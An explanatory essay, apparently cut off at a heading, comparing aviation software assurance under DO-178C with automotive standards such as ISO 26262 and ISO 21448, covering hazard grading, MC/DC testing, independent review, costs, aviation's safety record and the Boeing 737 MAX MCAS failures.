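# Should self-driving software be built and audited like aircraft software?

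## What software assurance is and what is being proposed for self-driving cars

Software assurance means producing evidence that a program is safe enough for its job. Civil aviation has a strict form of it. Companies that write airliner software generally follow a guidance document called DO-178C. They write code under fixed rules, link it to written requirements, and show the records to people who did not write the code, including the aviation authority. Car makers have their own standards, mostly voluntary, which were developed on the assumption that a human driver is at the wheel and can step in.

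An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does all of the driving, within set conditions, without a human supervising it. Should its software have to meet the requirements that regulators set for airliner software? A robotaxi has nobody who can take over from the computer, as an airliner's two pilots can. But a car in trouble can usually stop, unlike an aircraft at 10,000 metres.

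The proposal to treat cars like aircraft usually combines coding standards, traceability and third-party audits, and sometimes adds a general quality certificate such as ISO 9001. These measures catch different errors, and a car could pass any one of them while failing the others.

### What each practice catches

Take a car that brakes as hard as it can on a motorway, with traffic close behind and nothing in front.

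One possible cause is a programming mistake, such as reading a variable before storing a value in it. The C language, which engineers use heavily in safety-critical software, allows this. A coding standard is a set of rules for writing source code, and the usual one in cars is MISRA C, from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) compared six standards for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It lists the dangers that MISRA C addresses as programmers misunderstanding the language, compilers translating it differently, and C's weak checking while a program runs.

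Code can also follow every coding rule and still be incomplete. For example, the designers may decide that the car can brake hard only when radar and camera agree, but nobody programs the check. Coding rules won't reveal the omission, because they apply only to code that has been written. Traceability can reveal it, because it requires recorded links from each hazard to a requirement, from the requirement to code, and from the code to tests, which engineers can follow in either direction. An engineer who starts from the requirement that radar and camera agree will find no code linked to it. Tracing from code back to requirements can also reveal functions that nobody asked for.

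Even if the links all exist on paper, a team that is late for a launch could mark the braking tests as passed without running them, and would be unlikely to report it. A third-party audit, by an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer, is meant to catch skipped steps and the optimism of people who want to ship. Its weakness is that outsiders know the design less well than the people they are checking. Van Eikema Hommes doubted that truly independent reviewers could find dangers the developers had missed, especially when the developers hand them a file full of evidence that the system is safe. The suggested alternative was to make the engineering team follow good practice at every stage. That may be right, but it doesn't address the problem of teams that cheat.

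The same crash can happen a fourth way, when the car's software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard from the international standards body ISO (2022), includes almost exactly this example. The car can brake for the sign even when the code is clean, the links are complete and the audit is honest.

### Requirements, hazards and two kinds of evidence

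A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car braking when it should not. Engineers derive safety requirements by listing hazards and working out what would prevent them. Verification checks that the software meets its requirements, and validation checks that the requirements were the right ones. Suppose the requirement is to classify every object correctly in a fixed set of test images, but the set leaves out a kind of road sign the car will encounter. Software that meets this requirement passes verification but fails validation.

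This matters for the aviation proposal because much of what it would add is verification. According to Van Eikema Hommes, most software-related accidents come from missing or incomplete requirements, not from coding errors. That claim rests on a 2012 book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, and the NHTSA report has no accident count of its own, so the claim is better treated as informed opinion than as a measured share. Whatever the share, software that obeys every coding rule can still only be as good as its requirements. DO-178C does not solve this by itself, because software teams who use it take their safety requirements from the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft system.

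Independence comes in degrees. An "independent" checker may be a colleague at the next desk, someone in another department, an outside firm or a government inspector.

All the evidence described so far is process evidence, meaning evidence about how people made the software. Outcome evidence is about how the software performs, in tests and on the road. Process evidence can be collected before anyone is hurt. Outcome evidence measures what people care about, but it accumulates slowly. On American roads, a little more than one person dies per hundred million miles driven, so a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before its fatality record means much. Good process evidence doesn't guarantee good outcomes, and the case for mandatory audits depends heavily on whether companies with good paperwork have fewer failures.

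Who reviews the safety evidence, and when, depends on a country's vehicle law. Europe and Japan use type approval, in which a government authority approves a vehicle design before sale. The United States uses self-certification, so the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets federal standards and the regulator, NHTSA, enforces them afterwards. US law also requires those standards to be stated in objective terms, so NHTSA generally writes them as performance tests that both the company and the agency can run. As Van Eikema Hommes pointed out, process standards have no comparable pass-or-fail measurement. A rule such as "trace every safety requirement to code" therefore fits awkwardly into current American vehicle law, whereas a type-approval authority can withhold approval until it has seen the records.

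### ISO 26262 and how it grades a hazard

Car makers already do a good deal of this. Their main standard for electronics, ISO 26262, is voluntary. It first appeared in November 2011 as an adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. ISO 26262 recommends the MISRA C coding rules, and its software part includes evidence of traceability, requirements management and change control. The larger differences from aviation are in how engineers set the level of strictness and who does the checking.

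The grade is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers reach it by scoring a hazard on severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Unintended full braking on a motorway works out like this:

- **Severity.** The car behind runs into the back at speed, and people may die. That is S3, the top class.
- **Exposure.** This is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would do harm, and not how often the fault occurs. Driving with other traffic behind takes up well over a tenth of driving time, which makes it E4, again the top class.
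- **Controllability.** The driver behind has perhaps a second to react, and the driver inside may have no means of releasing brakes that a computer is holding on. That is C3, difficult or impossible to control.

S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D. For hazards of severity S3, the grades are:

| Exposure | C1 (simple to control) | C2 (normally controllable) | C3 (difficult or impossible) |
|---|---|---|---|
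| E1 (very low) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 (low) | QM | A | B |
| E3 (medium) | A | B | C |
| E4 (high) | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management and means that ordinary good practice is enough. For all severities, including the milder ones, engineers can find the grade by adding the three scores: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. In slow town traffic the same braking fault might score S2, E4 and C3, which is ASIL C. Engineers must use the worst scenario, though, so the hazard keeps its D. They then write a safety goal ("prevent unintended braking"), and the hardware and software requirements under that goal inherit its grade.

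Changing one score by one point moves the grade by a whole letter, and the scores often rest on judgement. Van Eikema Hommes worked through an adaptive cruise control that fails to slow the car enough on a tight exit ramp, so that it may hit the vehicle in front. The severity is S3 because the crash could kill. But exit ramps are a small part of driving (E2), and the standard's own examples list the loss of a driver assistance function as easy to control (C0 or C1), so the scenario is graded QM. Other scenarios might raise the final grade, but it was unclear what evidence supported the controllability score.

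DO-178C's software levels, from A (strictest) to E, depend only on the worst effect of a failure. The reasoning is that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error the way they can for a part that wears out. Van Eikema Hommes considered this the most conservative of the approaches compared.

Removing the driver closes some of that gap without any change to the standard. Controllability in ISO 26262 does cover people outside the vehicle, but it depends mostly on a driver braking or steering in time, which passengers in the back seat of a robotaxi cannot do. If C rises to 3 because there is no driver, the exit-ramp hazard goes from QM to B.

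### Who checks the work under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 has three kinds of check. In a confirmation review, a reviewer examines a key document, such as the hazard analysis. In a functional safety audit, an auditor examines whether the team followed the process. In a functional safety assessment, an assessor makes the overall judgement on whether the product is safe as the standard defines it, taking into account the results of the reviews and audits, as the car-technology site 42how explains.

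ISO 26262 generally requires more independence between assessor and developer at stricter ASILs. At ASIL D, the assessor must come from outside the department that did the work, with separate management, resources and authority over release, but may work for the same company. Many manufacturers hire outside assessors, though the standard does not require them to. The proposal for third-party audits would add that requirement.

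Van Eikema Hommes saw a practical problem even with the existing rule. A company may have only a few experts in a technology and may already have spread them across several projects, which makes it hard to find a reviewer who is both competent and independent. This could be an argument against strict independence, but it is at least as good an argument for bringing in outsiders, if there are any with the right expertise.

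ISO (2018) published the software part of the current, second edition of ISO 26262 in December of that year, confirmed it in 2024, and has since marked it for revision. Its scope excludes "the nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken, and this exclusion matters a great deal for self-driving cars.

### Harm without a malfunction, and certificates for companies

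ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, which ISO 26262 leaves out. ISO 26262 defines hazards as coming from malfunctioning behaviour, and ISO 21448 uses the same definition with "malfunctioning" replaced by "hazardous". The car that brakes for a road sign has no fault in this sense. It has a functional insufficiency, which is exposed by a triggering condition on the road. The insufficiency may lie in the specification (nobody wrote down that an uncommon sign exists) or in performance (the sensor or algorithm is not good enough). Developers look for triggering conditions, test against scenarios they know to be dangerous, and estimate the remaining risk from scenarios they have not thought of. They also set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per so many kilometres, and keep monitoring after release. ISO extended this edition to all levels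 of driving automation and included the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in its scope. The standard provides a framework and guidance, but its examples give the number of kilometres only as "X", so a company has to choose the figure and defend it. It may do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. An American standard, UL 4600, covers safety cases for vehicles without drivers.

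ISO 9001 certifies a company's management system, not its product. ISO (2026) describes the requirements as generic and intended for any organisation, whatever its size or products, so a bakery and a brake supplier can hold the same certificate. The automotive extension, IATF 16949, is more detailed. According to DQS, a German certification body that sells these audits, suppliers must have control plans for each stage of production, a formal approval process for parts, audits that cover every shift, and a method for analysing failures in the field. An outside auditor carries out a two-stage initial audit, then visits every year, with a full renewal every three years. No law requires the certificate, but a parts maker without one will struggle to sell to the large manufacturers. Certification is a reasonable way to check whether a factory can make brake sensors consistently, but a buyer can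 learn very little from it about whether a driving system recognises a pedestrian at night.

Both standards are in transition. The new edition of ISO 9001 came out in September 2026, on the 16th according to NSF's *ISO 9001:2026 Published on September 16, 2026*. The changes look modest. SGS's *ISO 9001:2026* lists editorial improvements and more emphasis on matters such as quality culture and ethical behaviour. Companies have three years to adapt, and certificates to the 2015 edition lapse after 30 September 2029, according to DNV's *ISO 9001 revision*. The current IATF 16949 dates from 2016 and builds on the 2015 edition of ISO 9001. DQS expected a successor in 2027, which seems early because the revision is due to start only in October 2026.

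### The parts of a self-driving system

Engineers commonly divide a driving system into sensing, planning and acting, and ISO 21448 uses the same division. Cameras, radar and usually lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects, such as cyclists and parked vans. Prediction software estimates where each object will be in the next few seconds. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and control software turns these into steering, braking and acceleration. The system also has a map, a way to locate the car on it, and monitoring software that brings the car to a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside, when a sensor ices over or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. Some operators also have staff who assist the car remotely, and ISO 21448 also covers them where their help could create a hazard.

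A learned component is software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from rules a programmer wrote. Perception is almost always learned, because nobody has written rules that can pick out a pedestrian in every kind of light and clothing. Prediction is mostly learned too. Planning varies by company, but often a network proposes a path and hand-written rules can reject it. The code that controls brakes and steering is mostly conventional. Some developers train one large network to turn camera images into a path, which leaves fewer points inside the system where an engineer could set a requirement and test whether it is met.

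Aviation practices suit some of these parts better than others. Brake control software is close to what aircraft engineers already certify. MISRA C can govern the code that runs a neural network, but not the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. The requirement "detect pedestrians" can be traced only to the network as a whole, since no particular line of code implements it. Auditors can still examine the training data, the test results and the records of both, if there is agreement on what good records look like.

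The next edition of ISO 26262 may supply part of that. UL Solutions' *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024) lists plans to adapt the software part to machine learning, add guidance on handling training data, and align the standard with two newer documents, ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving and PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. The English version, *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), gives 2027 as the earliest release date. The parts appear to be moving at different speeds. An undated ISO project page lists Part 7, on production and operation, as a working draft, while the ballot on the draft of Part 8, on supporting processes, runs from 14 October 2026 into January 2027 (ISO, 2026). Until the new edition appears, companies that follow ISO 26262 are working to the 2018 text.

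## Airliner software under DO-178C

DO-178C lists objectives and lets companies choose their own methods of meeting them. For example, a company must show that its software requirements are accurate and that it has tested each one. RTCA, an American non-profit organisation in which government and industry write aviation guidance together, issued the first DO-178 in the early 1980s, DO-178B in 1992 and DO-178C in 2011. Most research on the approach concerns DO-178B, but it is still relevant because DO-178C kept most of the older text and added supplements on newer techniques.

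The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software meets its airworthiness rules. It certifies whole aircraft and engines, not software by itself. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2011) explains that dangerous situations often arise between systems that nobody expected to affect one another. In one incident, false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched made the slats on the front of the wings retract during take-off. An engineer who examined either system alone might have found nothing wrong.

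### How the worst failure sets the level

Engineers first list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail. The worst effect sets the software level, which determines how many objectives apply.

| Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: prevents safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
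| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Statements |
| Minor | – | D | 26 | No set amount |
| None | – | E | 0 | No set amount |

The number of objectives rises most from level D to level C. Level A adds only two objectives to level B, one of which is MC/DC, a demanding measure of testing. Level A also requires more checks by someone other than the developer, around thirty in total, though published counts differ slightly.

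Only seven of the 71 objectives cover development, while 43 cover checking the requirements, design, code and tests. This breakdown comes from Uchenick's white paper in *Coverity*, written for a company that sells code-analysis tools.

The target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours comes from a rough calculation. Suppose a fleet of 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. Each aircraft has 10 systems, with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions per system. For none of those 100 conditions to occur in the fleet's lifetime, each must have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Fleets are now much larger and fly more, but the target has not changed.

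How does that compare with driving? A little over one death per hundred million miles, at an average of 30 miles an hour, is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The budget for a single catastrophic failure condition in an airliner is some 300 times smaller. Added up over all 100 conditions, though, the aircraft's budget is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is only about three times smaller. (One airliner crash can of course kill hundreds of people.)

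The scheme's targets are failure rates, but nobody measures a failure rate under DO-178C. At the higher levels, companies instead produce more evidence that the software is correct. It isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a particular failure rate, and Rushby thought the question had received far too little attention.

### One requirement, from hazard to test

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after landing. They reduce lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels so the brakes can grip. If they rose while the aircraft was still well above the runway, it would drop. The software controlling the panels is level A if the safety engineers class that failure as catastrophic.

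The engineers responsible for the whole aircraft write a requirement that the spoilers extend only on the ground. The software team needs a more exact requirement, because a computer cannot directly detect that the aircraft has landed. In a simplified version of the logic on early Airbus A320s, the spoilers extend if the pilot has armed them and either both main landing gear legs are compressed or the main wheels are turning faster than 72 knots. The team records a link from this software requirement to the aircraft requirement, and from there to the hazard.

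The team then writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. They might name the sensors and give the time between readings. An engineer might also add a requirement that the computer ignore any signal shorter than a fifth of a second, because it could be electrical noise. Under DO-178C this is a derived requirement, because nobody responsible for the aircraft asked for it. The team must send it back to the aircraft's safety engineers, since it could delay the spoilers and lengthen a landing.

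The code may be one line: if armed and (legs compressed or wheels turning), extend. At level A, somebody other than its author compares the line with the low-level requirement. Reviewers also check that it follows the company's coding standard.

Testers write tests from the requirements rather than the code, because a tester who starts from the code tends to accept whatever it does as correct. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) recommends testing just below, exactly at and just above any threshold. If a programmer typed a threshold of 27 knots instead of 72, tests at 10 and 150 knots would still pass. Testers also link each test to the requirement it checks.

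Real projects have been less strict than this. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey of the American aviation software industry, conducted for NASA and the FAA, that received 300 replies. Only 9% of respondents said they handled derived requirements exactly as DO-178B asked. The most common method, at 40%, was to link the new requirement to an existing one that was somewhat related. The records then look complete, but the safety engineers may never learn that someone added a requirement. This matters because 23% of respondents had seen a derived requirement lead to a safety-related change in the system's design.

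### Four tests in place of eight

MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage. A condition is a single item that is true or false, such as "the pilot has armed the spoilers". A decision is the whole expression, such as "A and (B or C)". MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the other conditions stay the same.

Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

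| Test | A: armed | B: legs compressed | C: wheels turning | Spoilers extend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A matters. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. The lower levels require less. Statement coverage, the requirement at level C, needs only one test in which the spoilers extend. Decision coverage, which level B adds, needs one test where they extend and one where they don't.

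A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination of conditions takes 2ⁿ. Most decisions are too simple for the difference to matter. The tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues includes a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in five level A systems, of which 81% had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, running every combination of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

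The four tests in the table can miss a plausible mistake. Suppose the programmer is working in C and leaves out the brackets. The compiler parses the line as "(A and B) or C", so the spoilers extend whenever the wheels are turning fast enough, armed or not, including during the take-off run. All four tests still pass and still achieve MC/DC on the faulty code. Changing test 2 to "not armed, legs not compressed, wheels turning" would expose the error, and the new set would also satisfy the rule. The MISRA C coding standard helps by advising programmers to write out the brackets in expressions like this one.

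A programmer can also reduce the work without improving anything by splitting the line in two, first working out "on the ground" from B or C and then combining the result with A. Three tests can then achieve MC/DC on each line without showing that wheel speed alone can extend the spoilers. NASA's guidance is to simplify earlier, by rewriting the requirement without combined conditions where possible.

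Rushby saw three purposes in the MC/DC rule. The obvious one is to make engineers test the code thoroughly. The rule also forces them to write detailed requirements, since the tests come from the requirements but must exercise every branch of the code. If the requirement said only "extend on the ground", a tester would have no reason to try the landing gear and the wheels separately. Finally, the rule exposes code that no requirement calls for. If someone left in a maintenance function that raises the spoilers on a technician's command, no test based on the requirements would reach it, and the gap in coverage would reveal it. Rushby worried that a company might propose a cheaper method that tests just as thoroughly, and lose the other two benefits without anyone noticing.

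Engineers were divided about MC/DC. In the survey by Hayhurst and colleagues, 71% of respondents with level A experience said that it rarely or never found errors, but 21 people said it had found safety-critical ones. A method that rarely finds errors may still be worth using if the ones it finds could bring down an aircraft, but the survey doesn't show whether cheaper testing would have found the same errors.

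### Who does the checking

A company first gives the FAA a plan for meeting the objectives. Reviews usually take place after planning, during development, during testing and at the end. Finally, the company submits a summary of what it did and an index identifying the exact version of the software.

Designated engineering representatives, rather than FAA staff, do much of this reviewing. The FAA approves them, but the companies employ them or hire them as consultants. They can approve much of the technical data on the FAA's behalf. Rushby acknowledged that this looks like a conflict of interest, but argued that an employee may know the system far better than a visitor from the government and that the arrangement provides many more reviewers. Unlike the FAA, European authorities charge companies for oversight. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes later brought heavy criticism of delegation in general.

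In the 1999 survey, more than 80% of the 177 people who had worked with a software designee were satisfied. About 20% said that designees they had worked with lacked an adequate background, most often in software engineering. Only 5% thought designees had too much authority. These answers came from the industry that the designees were checking, including some designees themselves, so they are better evidence that the system was convenient than that it was strict.

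The independence that DO-178B requires can come from a different person in the same organisation. Outside checks come from the regulator, or from a designee who is a consultant. Requiring self-driving companies to hire outside auditors for all their software would therefore go beyond what DO-178C requires of aircraft makers. However, car makers in the United States do not go through the final government approval that aircraft makers do.

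### DO-178C and ISO 26262 compared

Van Eikema Hommes's comparison covered the first edition of ISO 26262, but the features below carried over into the second.

| | DO-178C | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Airborne software | Electronic systems in cars, both hardware and software |
| Source of safety requirements | Engineers responsible for the whole aircraft supply them | The team derives them from its own hazard analysis |
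| Basis of the grade | Severity | Severity, exposure and controllability |
| Methods | Companies choose them | The standard lists many, including fault tree analysis |
| Treatment of the human operator | Mentions the crew only when describing failures | Considers mainly whether the driver can control the hazard |
| Evidence at the end | Plans, requirements, code, test results and problem reports | A safety case built from similar records |
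| Final approval | The aviation authority, as part of approving the aircraft | No government approval under the standard itself |

Van Eikema Hommes considered the two approaches to evidence very similar, and thought the term "safety case" could cause trouble because people who set out to prove a system safe can end up looking only for supporting evidence. A plainer name such as "lifecycle document" might be less confusing.

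The techniques also overlap, since ISO 26262 already recommends MC/DC, most strongly at ASIL D. A law that copied aviation's techniques into car regulation would therefore change less than one that copied aviation's approval process.

### What it costs

The most quoted cost figures come from consultants and vendors. In *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, Hilderman (2014), a certification consultant, estimated that DO-178B raised costs by 20 to 40% and warned that DO-178C could cost more in some cases. Uchenick put certification at $25 to $100 per line of code, or $2.5 million to $10 million for 100,000 lines, and said the scrutiny of the most critical code could double that. Uchenick cites no data for the range and was promoting a tool as a way to reduce the cost.

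Uchenick describes a recent certification that shows the work behind such figures. It had about 1,300 software requirements and a test procedure for every two to four of them, or roughly 325 to 650 procedures, and people had to write and review documents for all of it. At the same $25 to $100 per line, a driving system with ten million lines of code would cost $250 million to $1 billion. This is only an illustration, because much of the code might belong at a lower software level and a price per line doesn't indicate what checking a neural network would cost.

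The 1999 survey is older but has less of a sales motive behind it. Hayhurst and colleagues asked which activities were expensive, which were valuable, and how much of the work companies would do if it were not required, but they did not collect dollar amounts.

| Activity | Called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive | Called it somewhat or extremely valuable | Would do as much, or almost as much, without the rule |
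|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checking | 48% | 82% | 59% |
| Traceability | 55% or more | 87% | 66% |
| Quality assurance | about 32% | 57–79%, depending on the objective | 73% |
| MC/DC (level A only) | 75% | 48% | 24% |

Traceability was expensive but seems to have been worth it, since most companies would have paid for it anyway. If car companies are similar, a rule requiring traceability would mostly add costs for those that don't already do it, which are presumably the companies the rule is for. By contrast, most companies would cut back or drop MC/DC if they could. That could mean MC/DC is poor value, or that companies underinvest in preventing very rare disasters, which is one of the usual reasons for having a regulator.

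Some of the expense was waste. Fifty-five per cent of respondents had needed to update documents near the end of a project when the changes had no effect on safety or maintenance, and in most of those cases the updates delayed approval. Forty per cent said they produced some records purely for certification. Respondents who knew DO-178B better reported lower costs for independence, and companies with many approvals reported lower costs for quality assurance, so a first-time applicant, as every self-driving company would be, should expect to pay more. Better testing tools may have lowered some of these costs since 1999.

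### The safety record

Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. Daniels made a similar claim in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) about accidents that destroyed an aircraft, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. Both wrote before the 737 MAX crashes. The record was still extraordinary, but it depended on what counts as a software error.

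In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. One side of the main landing gear touched down about nine seconds before the other, and the wheels slid on the water without getting up to speed. Neither of the computer's conditions for being on the ground was met, so the spoilers stayed down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Daniels lists this among the incidents in which software followed requirements that turned out to be unsafe. The A320's software predates DO-178B, but that standard would also have had engineers test the code against those requirements, and the code would have passed.

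Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that the same pattern held more widely, with essentially all failures of flight software coming from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. The 1999 survey suggests that "none" is too strong, at least for errors that never caused an accident. Among its respondents, 28% had worked on a system in which a software-related error led to a service bulletin or an airworthiness directive, which are notices that describe a problem to operators or require them to fix it. Of the 146 causes they named, 69 were in the requirements, 32 in the design and 35 in the code. Coding errors made up about a quarter of the causes, even though the software complied with DO-178B. These errors may have been less dangerous than the faulty requirements, but the survey has no data on that.

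Both sets of evidence fit Van Eikema Hommes's view that faulty requirements cause more trouble than coding errors. But coding errors may be rarer in aircraft because companies spend so much on catching them.

#### Whether stricter levels produce better software

The obvious way to find out is to compare defect rates at different levels, but Daniels knew of no public data on those rates, even for level A alone. Companies keep their defect records private.

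One partial comparison of level A and level B software comes from the C-130J Hercules transport aircraft. Before taking delivery, the UK Ministry of Defence had outside firms examine the aircraft's software by static analysis, which means studying code without running it (Granville and Harrison, 1998). Andy German reported the results in 2003 and, as quoted by Daniels, found "no significant difference in anomaly rates" between the two levels. Taken at face value, this means the extra work at level A achieved nothing that static analysis could detect.

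It probably shouldn't be taken at face value, because Daniels, who had helped with the analysis at Lloyd's Register, later called it flawed. Chapman (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, quotes Daniels as saying that time pressure had forced the analysts to examine the code before anyone had tested it. Chapman asked whether that was true of all the code or only the part that Lloyd's Register saw, and whether it included the systems German had compared. A former Lloyd's Register team leader replied in the same thread that most of the software had not been through the full DO-178B process. Another message in the thread said the "anomalies" ranged from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents.

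If the objection about testing is right, the C-130J result is only weak evidence against level A. Under DO-178B, the one objective that level A added to level B was a testing rule, MC/DC, and code that nobody has tested can't show its benefit. The result isn't evidence for level A either.

According to the same discussion, the worst program in the C-130J analysis had 500 anomalies per thousand lines, and its code didn't match its design. An FAA designee apparently rejected it, and another supplier provided a replacement, which counts slightly in the regime's favour.

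#### Rushby's estimate

Rushby offered a way to connect evidence of correctness with a failure rate. Call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. This is stricter than meeting the requirements, which may themselves be wrong. Perfect software contributes nothing to the chance of failure, which leaves:

chance of failure ≤ (chance that the software is imperfect) × (chance that it fails if it is imperfect)

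Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and ask for enough random testing to show that its probability of failure is below about 10⁻³. Aircraft certification treats imperfect software as certain to fail, so the development process alone has to bring the probability of imperfection down to 10⁻⁹.

Rushby doubted that any process could reduce the chance of imperfect software to one in a billion. Software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several lesser incidents, and the systems involved had flown for far less than 10⁹ hours, so the failure rate of recent software might be around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft heavily, although they claim no credit for this under DO-178B. If that testing keeps the failure rate of imperfect software below 10⁻³ per hour, the chance that Level A software is imperfect works out at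 about one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷), which is impressive but far from one in a billion.

The inputs are guesses, and Rushby admits to taking shortcuts, such as mixing failures per use with failures per hour. The structure of the argument is more useful than the numbers. On these figures, a factor of a thousand comes from testing that DO-178B gives no credit for. A regulator that required the aviation process for cars, and accepted it in place of extensive testing, would lose that factor.

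The same reasoning supports adding a simple monitor that checks a few safety requirements while the main system runs and raises an alarm if the system breaks one. Because the monitor is small, engineers have a realistic chance of making it perfect. The combined failure rate is the main system's failure rate multiplied by the monitor's chance of being imperfect. If the main system fails once in 10⁴ hours and the monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the combined rate is about 10⁻⁷ per hour. Many self-driving systems have something similar in the hand-written rules that can reject a planned path. False alarms are the drawback, because a car may have to stop in traffic, whereas an aircraft's other systems can ignore a computer whose monitor has raised an alarm.

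#### Whether the standard deserves the credit

Even if the record is as good as it looks, Graydon and Holloway argue in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that it doesn't prove the standard caused it. Developers' carefulness might explain both why they follow the standard and why their software is safe. Nor has anyone properly measured the correlation between following the standard and safety. Companies have worked to several versions of DO-178, some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others, and serious failures are too rare to count with much confidence. A standard that worked for older aircraft might also work less well for more autonomous ones.

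In the 1999 survey, Hayhurst and colleagues asked respondents who had never worked on a system with a software-related error in service how much DO-178B had contributed to that record. Only 37% said it had made a major contribution, while the other 63% said it had made a minor one or none.

Rushby thought the standard probably works, but listed other things that may have helped. Few companies build aircraft systems, and most have done it for decades. Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers. Aircraft designs change in steps 10 or 20 years apart, which gives the standards committees time to keep up. Investigators study every accident and publish what they find. Self-driving companies have few of these advantages, and a law requiring DO-178C would not supply them. Rushby worried that outsourcing to firms without a safety tradition was eroding these advantages even in aviation.

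How much this matters for cars depends on what the standard does. Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, ran a workshop on the subject in 2014, and several participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standard. If so, it may mainly affect weaker teams, by teaching them good practice or keeping them out of the business. Or it may work by giving certifiers leverage, because a company that needs approval will agree to a safer design. A voluntary standard for cars could teach some good practice, but it would not give a regulator that leverage.

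Not knowing the cause also makes the standard hard to improve. RTCA's plan for the new version included a task to document the rationale for each objective, according to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012). According to Graydon and Holloway, the result briefly discusses the reasons for some objectives but gives no overall argument that meeting the objectives makes software safe. Daniels feared that companies trying to save money would drop an activity that looked useless but turned out to matter.

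Daniels proposed an experiment that would not need any company's private records. One team would check an open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to level D. A second team would check the same program to level C, then do the extra work for B and then A. The researchers would record the defects found and the effort required at each step. The results would show how much effort it took to find each additional defect, which is roughly what a car regulator would want to know before choosing a level. The experiment would not reveal much about faulty requirements.

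## Two aviation failures: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320 software recall

Rushby and Daniels praised the record of airliner software before October 2018. That month, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes into its flight, killing all 157 on board, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). On both flights, software pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

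In November 2025, regulators ordered airlines to replace flight-control software on about 6,000 Airbus A320-family aircraft after one of them pitched down by itself. Nobody died, and airlines had fixed nearly all the aircraft within three days. The A320 case mainly tests aviation's safety process after an aircraft is approved, rather than the process before approval, which the 737 MAX case mainly tests.

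### What MCAS did

The software at issue on the MAX was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function inside the flight control computer. The MAX had new engines, and in fast, tight turns its control column could feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS made the column feel heavier by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which tended to lower the nose.

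MCAS acted when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare it with the other.

Suppose that sensor breaks during a normal climb and reports a steep angle. With the flaps up and a pilot flying by hand, MCAS turns the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second. The pilot pulls back on the column, which moves the elevator (the hinged panel behind the stabiliser), and presses a switch to move the stabiliser back. MCAS stops. But the sensor still reports a steep angle, so MCAS resets and pushes the nose down again. If the pilot doesn't fully undo each push, the stabiliser can move so far that the elevator can't hold the nose up. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of Boeing's redesign.

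### How Boeing graded the hazard

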